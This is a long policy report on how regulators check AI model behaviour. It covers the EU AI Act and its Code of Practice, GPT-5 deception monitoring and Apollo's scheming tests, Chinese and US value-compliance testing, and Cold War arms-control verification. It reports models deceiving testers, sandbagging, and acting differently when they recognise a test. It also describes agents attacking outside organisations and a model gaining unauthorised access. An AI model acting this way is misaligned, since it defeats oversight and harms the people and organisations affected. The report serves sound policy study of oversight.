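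The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm, for example to public health or security. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If the accounts model runs on a model of that size, the duties apply to the provider of the larger model.

One of the AI Act's recitals refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but Article 55 does not mention alignment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is more detailed, and companies can sign it to help demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55(2), a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

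### Findings and documented effort

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to analyse four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to the chapter, it may result from misalignment, deception or a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

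The chapter also lists ten propensities as possible sources of risk. They include familiar faults such as bias and invented facts, as well as misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities harmfully (for example to deceive), "lawlessness", power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems.

| Part of the chapter | What the developer must do | Does it require a finding about the model? |
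|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Yes, but a label such as "moderate" is enough |
| Propensities | Consider the list when identifying risks, and test for relevant tendencies | No, only documented work |
| Outside evaluators | Appoint qualified, independent evaluators, with two exceptions | No, and the evaluators cannot veto a release |
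| Risk acceptance | Decide that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable before proceeding | Yes, made by the developer using criteria it wrote |
| Model report | Send test results and a detailed justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules | No new finding, only a record of the developer's decision |

The standard of effort is the state of the art, which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A developer therefore cannot excuse a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. But no current test can rule out hidden goals, so a developer could do everything the chapter requires and still not know whether its model has one.

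Evaluations must have "external validity", meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. For deception, this would require evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which nobody can provide. But a developer may be able to satisfy the requirement by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. The chapter also tells developers to "minimise" the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming deliberately, but does not require them to eliminate it.

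Outside evaluators should get more access than they usually have had, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

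The model report must specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority when they conflict, so officials have a standard fixed in advance to check the model against. The report must also contain at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model deceives its testers in 5% of runs, five samples have only a 23% chance of including a deceptive one (1 − 0.95^5). Officials can ask for more samples, and would need 45 to raise that chance to 90%.

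### How a developer accepts a risk

For loss of control, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may also include propensities. For instance, one tier might begin when a model can copy itself to another company's servers without help. A developer whose model falls well short of that tier could accept the risk without determining what the model is inclined to do. METR used similar reasoning in its October review of Anthropic.

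Once a model reaches a dangerous tier, that reasoning no longer works, so the developer has to rely more on safeguards. Its safety margin must allow for someone or something subverting them.

The chapter does not set a level of acceptable risk, so one company could delay a model under its own strict limit while a competitor releases a similar model under a looser one. The AI Office can challenge the looser limit, but developers do not need its approval before release. Their model report is due when the model goes on the market, and they sometimes get another 15 business days. Officials may therefore read the full justification after the public has begun using the model.

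### What OpenAI published about deception in GPT-5

Signatories have to publish summaries of their model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from system cards, which companies publish when they release models. OpenAI published GPT-5's system card on August 7, 2025, five days after Article 55 began to apply.

OpenAI measured deception by using an automated monitor to compare the model's written reasoning with its answers. A response could count as deceptive if, for example, it falsely stated that the model had used a tool. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for o3, an earlier model.

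OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of its flags were correct. Out of 10,000 responses, it would flag 210, of which about 170 would be deceptive, and miss about 32 other deceptive responses. The roughly 40 false flags nearly offset the 32 misses, so the estimated rate of deception stays at about 2%.

This is better evidence than a score from an artificial test because it reflects ordinary use. But it depends on the model writing down reasoning that reveals the deception, and it covers common situations much better than rare ones.

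Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5 in scenarios designed to elicit deception. The model acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs, about half the rate for o3. It sometimes identified a scenario as a test and was less likely to deceive in those runs, so its rate in real use could be higher.

The system card gives a regulator a measured rate, a comparison with an earlier model and an outside check. This evidence could support a claim that GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3 under the conditions OpenAI and Apollo examined. The Code does not require OpenAI to show that GPT-5 had no hidden goal.

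### Who drafted the Code and who changed it

According to Euronews (2025), the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter, including Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests.

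The list of propensities changed less across drafts than the rules around it. The first draft, in November 2024, already included a tendency to deceive, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. The second draft added performance indicators for each measure, which would have given officials more specific things to check, but the third draft removed them.

Companies had more influence over which risks developers must always assess. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination optional, and the third draft did so. Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the compulsory list, arguing that it depends heavily on how a product uses a model, but the drafters kept it.

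CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* says that the second draft required outside assessment before release only in residual cases, after industry representatives called a general requirement burdensome and unfeasible. Groups concerned about long-term risks wanted outside assessment to be mandatory, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed.

Microsoft still objected to the third draft's version, arguing that the Code should encourage outside assessment without requiring it, because the science of evaluation was "nascent" and there were few expert assessors. It made this argument in a position paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The company sent the paper to the German economy ministry on April 8, 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in Germany's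 register of lobbyists.

Microsoft was right that testing methods are immature, but that weakens a developer's own tests as much as an outsider's. The shortage of assessors was a better argument, though the exception for developers that cannot find one largely addresses it. The final text kept the general requirement but dropped another rule Microsoft opposed, which would have made developers submit forecasts of a model's capabilities and risks four weeks after notifying the Commission, often before training was complete.

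Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that the drafters held special workshops for model developers, to which fifteen US companies were reportedly invited. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, and CSIS put industry's share at roughly 20%. Both accounts can be accurate, since developers could have been outnumbered and still had better access. Several members of the European Parliament later alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

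By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Meta said in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and it later refused. Meta still has to comply with Article 55.

### Enforcement since August 2026

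The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

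These companies can answer many questions about safety from their records, but checking the answers takes skilled staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who wrote the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the 10^25 threshold, whereas they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers.

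After OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations, the Commission sharpened its language. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

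Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could help a company whose unreleased model escaped from a test. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's case would be stronger if the same model, or a very similar one, were already on sale in the EU.

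The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. The AI Office could check whether a company met that deadline without deciding what the model intended. But the duty, like California's reporting rule, depends on the company noticing the incident.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It does not need to prove that the model is misaligned. A break-in would help support such a concern, but the mere possibility of a hidden goal probably would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies while civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

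## What happens when a government orders a model to hold certain values?

The EU's Code calls for developers to study a model's tendencies but mostly lets them decide which ones are acceptable. China and the United States go further by specifying which values a model should express. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to generate content that upholds "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Read literally, both rules govern a model's disposition, because they cover every answer it might give. Officials in both countries then had to decide what would count as evidence of compliance.

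### China's examination

The Interim Measures forbid content such as incitement to subvert state power but contain no test for it. Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A government standards committee, TC260, set the standard for that assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including separatism, harm to the country's image, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

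The provider writes three banks of questions, draws random samples from them and counts how often the model responds acceptably. The table's last column gives results for an imaginary chatbot.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Imaginary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%) |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
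| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) |

The chatbot passes, provided that software checking further samples for the first test also finds at least 90% of the answers acceptable. But because the pass marks apply to each test as a whole rather than to each risk, it could pass all three tests while giving a forbidden answer to every question about separatism. The first bank needs only 50 questions on each of the socialist-values risks, so a sample of half the bank would include about 25 on separatism, which would account for about a third of the chatbot's 70 unacceptable answers. The second bank needs only 20 on each, of which about 12 would be in the sample, and these would account for all the chatbot's failures to refuse.

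The 93% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but only for questions in the provider's own bank.

A national standard with the same thresholds, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It puts the 90% requirement in its main text but leaves the refusal rates and question bank sizes to an appendix "for reference". Some of the companies that must pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

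The 2025 standard also tells providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. A checker assesses this by reading the provider's plan for finding backdoors and its inspection records, so a provider can comply even if its method could never have found one. The 2024 document urged caution about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but included no test questions or pass mark for these abilities.

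Under the 2024 rules, a provider can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The provider submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China was also testing companies' models itself by asking them questions, so a provider could pass its own lenient assessment and still fail the official one. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting.

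### Filed models outside the test

DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the public in China, where such services have to file. Outsiders have tested its models in ways the Chinese exam does not require. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, asked DeepSeek-R1 1,360 questions on subjects politically sensitive in China. The model refused about 85% of them, and the testers could often get round a refusal by rewording the request. The standard calls for 95%, but Promptfoo chose its own questions, and a Chinese examiner might have wanted the model to answer some of them.

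The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models in the same tests complied with 8%.

In a November 2025 study, the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the results when the prompts did not mention politics, and in 27% when they added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow official values might have accidentally caused this, but did not establish the cause. None of the 31 risks covers insecure code, so a provider could follow the standard's tests exactly and not notice the flaws.

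These studies suggest that the exam's pass marks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when people reword requests or use it for other work. They don't prove that a model passed the exam and later failed it, because the testers may have used a different version from the one DeepSeek assessed, and two of the three findings concern behaviour that the exam barely covers.

### The American order and its documents

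In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the executive order. The office had held listening sessions with industry beforehand, according to GovExec (2025). The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer that published a slanted instruction to its model might therefore comply with this last rule.

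Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (such as a system card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already published most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about training, standing instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests, but should, where practicable, avoid demanding the model's weights. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

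One bias test that Vought suggests uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics. For example, a tester might ask for a speech defending a Republican senator's tax plan and then for one defending a Democrat's. Suppose the model helps with both speeches in 460 of 500 pairs, only with the Democrat's in 28, and only with the Republican's in 12. If the model had no lean, the 40 mismatched pairs would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the tester has good evidence of a lean. But the model treated both parties alike in 92% of pairs, and neither the order nor the guidance sets a pass mark for neutrality.

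The two principles can also conflict. If a candidate claims that unemployment has doubled when official figures show it fell, an answer that gives both sides equal weight is neutral but not truthful. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a Washington Post analysis of the political lean of models' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning side. An agency would still need to know which answers were accurate before deciding whether either model broke the order.

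### From "truthful" to "reasonable efforts"

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a contract clause for systems in which AI is a main function. It requires contractors to test for bias, including with prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. If a contractor fails to fix a material breach, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions or terminate the contract.

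The contractor's only warranty on truthfulness is that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. If the accounts model falsely told a department official that it had telephoned a supplier, the answer would violate the truth-seeking principle, but the developer could still have met its warranty if its training and tests had been reasonable. The developer would have to correct the problem at its own expense only if the department reported repeated or systemic errors.

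The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, wrote three versions of its contract terms. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. It also let the government test a deployed system at any time with benchmarks that it did not have to disclose. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

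The June draft removed the reference to diversity, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract on this ground. Contractors could keep their weights secret. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still called the rules hard to implement. 商傳媒 reports that the group argued that language models give probabilistic answers and so cannot be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

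The industry largely got what it wanted. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and drops the ban on building in partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful within seven days. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

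Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles". She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The executive order still stands, so agencies may buy only models that follow the principles, even though the GSA no longer spells them out in its contracts. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

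### Is a test better than a vague duty?

Both governments began by making demands about values and ended up requiring evidence that an official can file, mainly sampled answers in China and documents in the United States. There is a good case for this, because a company cannot plan around a duty to "uphold core socialist values" or to be "neutral", and an official can use such vague words to punish anyone. With a 90% pass mark on a published list of risks, the company knows what to aim for and can cite that standard if an official objects.

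Sampling answers also works better for checking compliance with these rules than with a rule against hidden goals. A censor wants to keep certain sentences off people's screens, and a purchasing officer wants accurate and fair answers, so neither needs to know whether the model "believes" what it writes. They still have to generalise from a sample, but sampling real conversations would make that easier.

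A provider could pass the refusal test by training its model to refuse anything about politics, so the Chinese standard also requires the model to answer questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. But a provider of a specialised model can leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions its model must answer, as long as it adds them to the bank the model must refuse. This allows a shopping assistant to pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

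The case against is that developers will train for whatever officials measure. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, and its method for assessing answers does not require questions the model has never seen. Monthly updates to the banks help, but the provider writes those too. A model could learn to refuse questions with familiar wording, which would be consistent with how easily Promptfoo got round R1's refusals.

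American vendors face a weaker version of this problem because the government can write its own questions and keep them secret. Secrecy makes the test harder to train for, but it also means that vendors cannot know what they have to achieve. The final GSA clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant. Officials could keep the questions secret but publish the pass mark and the grading rules, as examiners do for many professional qualifications.

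The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause allows suspension "at any time". So a vendor can lose business without failing any test, which gives it a reason to train its model to suit the officials in charge.

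## How did arms-control treaties deal with what could not be verified?

During the Cold War, negotiators often chose what to limit based on what they would be able to observe. A government that doubts a company's answers can demand its records or suspend its product, but it has no such power over another country. It can check that country's compliance with a treaty only by watching from outside or by persuading it to grant access.

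| Treaty | What it limits or bans | How the parties check | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Underground tests |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and on-site inspection | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
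| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspection | Work for peaceful purposes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and on-site inspection | Work for peaceful purposes |

### Underground tests

From 1946, American officials argued that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to check it, while Soviet officials wanted to ban the weapons first. By 1957, both sides thought a ban on nuclear tests might be a manageable first step. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that President Eisenhower still refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system.

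Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. The experts had measurements from only one, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But their report said that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*). Someone would have to visit the sites of those earthquakes, and the experts left it unclear who would decide when a visit was necessary.

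The United States then carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and five of them produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959, they drew different conclusions from the same five explosions. With *M* as the seismic magnitude and *Y* as the explosion's size in kilotons, the Americans proposed

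*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet scientists proposed

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for one kiloton the American formula gives a seismic magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this difference had large consequences for monitoring. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and some seismic stations' readings, which they considered unreliable, while the Americans had used all the readings.

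American physicists also argued that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of 300. The monitoring system would then miss an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

Barth finds that each scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support either reading. Burr and Montford say the American reassessment turned out to be wrong.

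The diplomats then bargained over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. In the early 1960s, American officials usually asked for 20 inspections, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three. In April 1963, the United States and Britain proposed seven, according to an official history from the LBJ Library (2025). Suppose there were 100 unidentified tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. The chance of reaching at least one test would be 68% with 20 inspections, 31% with seven, and 14% with three.

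A 31% chance of exposure might have deterred a cautious government. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not want any inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position."

The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty they signed on August 5, 1963. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, a considerable gain for public health, but they routinely tested underground afterward. The US Defense Department increased funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Negotiators did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

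### Launchers and warheads

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972, the two countries agreed on SALT I without any inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference mainly to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to watch the other.

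Satellites could photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build and cannot move. SALT I therefore froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement set separate limits for submarines. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which are satellites and other instruments a state uses without entering the other's territory.

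SALT I limited launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union competed in warheads instead. Satellites could not see under a missile's nose cone to count its warheads. Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called their ability to tell a missile with several warheads from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent" (Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*). The United States fitted 550 of its Minuteman missiles with three warheads each, which added 1,100 warheads, compared with one per missile, without any new silos. The Soviet Union later put even more warheads on its larger missiles.

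Negotiators found partial substitutes for counting warheads. Perry cites a report that the Soviet Union agreed to display its equipment for handling multiple warheads next to the silos of missiles that carried them. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had been tested with them. That rule overcounted some missiles, but each side could observe the other's flight tests.

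The wording of the limits also mattered. During SALT I, the United States announced how much larger it thought the agreement allowed new missiles to be. The Soviet Union had not agreed to that interpretation and deployed missiles that exceeded it. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later told a senator he was "not sure what binding force" a unilateral American statement had on the Soviets.

### Why zero is easier to check than a number

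Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. Perry wrote in 1977 that satellites might be able to verify a total ban on land-mobile missiles but probably not a numerical limit.

Violations of a total ban are easier to detect than violations of a numerical limit. Suppose satellites have a 10% chance of spotting any given missile on any given day, and analysts cannot tell one missile from another. If a treaty allows 100 missiles and a country secretly has 120, satellites will spot about 12 a day instead of 10. Random variation of about three sightings a day would hide the difference, and averaging over many days would help only if the analysts knew the 10% figure precisely. Under a total ban, satellites would have an 88% chance each day of spotting at least one of 20 hidden missiles, and one clear photograph would prove the violation.

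A ban also leaves a country with no lawful reason to train crews or test the missiles. When the United States presented a draft treaty that replaced a limit with a ban, Reagan described its verification rules as "tailored to a double global zero outcome", meaning that both countries would eliminate their longer- and shorter-range missiles of this class worldwide. The draft also banned production and flight tests.

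Satellites alone were still not enough to verify compliance. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty, signed in December 1987, allowed much narrower access. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. At the signing, Reagan repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify" (Reagan Library, 2020).

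*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991 and that an American team leader co-signed the inspection report. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a new missile. Detecting the suspected violation was not enough to make Russia comply, and after years of Russian denials the United States withdrew in 2019.

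### What "effective" verification means

American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles under these arrangements, and they accepted that risk rather than demand proof that no violation existed. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the official American standard during the 1970s was "adequate" verification, which the Reagan administration changed to "effective" verification, with more emphasis on inspection. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

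Suppose a country needs 200 secret missiles to gain a real advantage and can build ten a month, which would take 20 months. If its rival would probably notice within eight months and needs another ten months to respond, verification is effective, even though the cheating country could have 80 illegal missiles by the time its rival notices.

Governments used similar reasoning before the term existed. The Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without providing for inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty assessment that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new battleship. Espionage could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought such a violation was too small to matter.

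The standard depends on evidence being clear as well as early. Perry warned that a democracy might not be able to start an expensive military build-up, or take military action, if signs of cheating were gradual and ambiguous. A government that wanted to publicise a violation might also have to reveal how its intelligence services had discovered it.

### The biological weapons ban

Perry thought states could do without verification if they trusted each other, or if violations would be obvious or unimportant. In 1972, the second condition seemed to hold for biological weapons. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, and its military considered these weapons less reliable than nuclear ones.

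The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins whose type or amount cannot be justified by protective, medical or other peaceful uses. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow it for a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation there.

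The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme's scale when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

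Meanwhile, governments had asked experts whether anyone could verify the ban. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 possible measures, which the group examined over four sessions. Some could be done remotely, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations or using satellites. Others required visits, in which inspectors might interview staff, take samples, check for key equipment or carry out medical examinations.

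The experts found that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the convention, and that some inherently could not distinguish prohibited from permitted work. They also tried five combinations of measures. Declarations and visits might work better together than alone, for example because inspectors would know from a declaration what to look for, but combining measures did not remove every weakness. The experts concluded that the measures could increase confidence in compliance to varying degrees.

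The report was more encouraging about whether inspections would expose companies' commercial secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had tried an inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had tried one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that no secrets had been exposed.

In 1994, the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a binding agreement. Its mandate was to develop measures that were reliable but as non-intrusive as possible (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group produced a draft protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk, and negotiations then collapsed. The convention's voluntary exchange of information had been no substitute, since SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute,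 found that only 12 of its more than 130 members had taken part in all seven rounds by 1993.

### Why chemical weapons were easier

The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits peaceful work with dangerous substances, yet it has a permanent body of inspectors. Its drafters could list the chemicals that mattered and set the quantities above which a factory must declare them. The biological experts thought that many of their measures needed agreed lists, but they found such lists difficult to draw up.

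Inspectors can also learn more from the quantity of a chemical agent than from that of a biological one. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which it has to make and store, but it can start a biological weapon from a tiny sample. If bacteria double every 30 minutes, one milligram becomes a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours. A laboratory could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it again afterwards.

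Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, the last of them in the United States in July 2023, but they could not be sure that countries had declared everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but the inspection body later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Member countries can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

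### When inspection reveals too much

The American objections to the biological protocol are an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspection has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting country, but not so much that it endangers the inspected one. Coe and Vaynman model this with one country that could arm secretly and another that monitors it.

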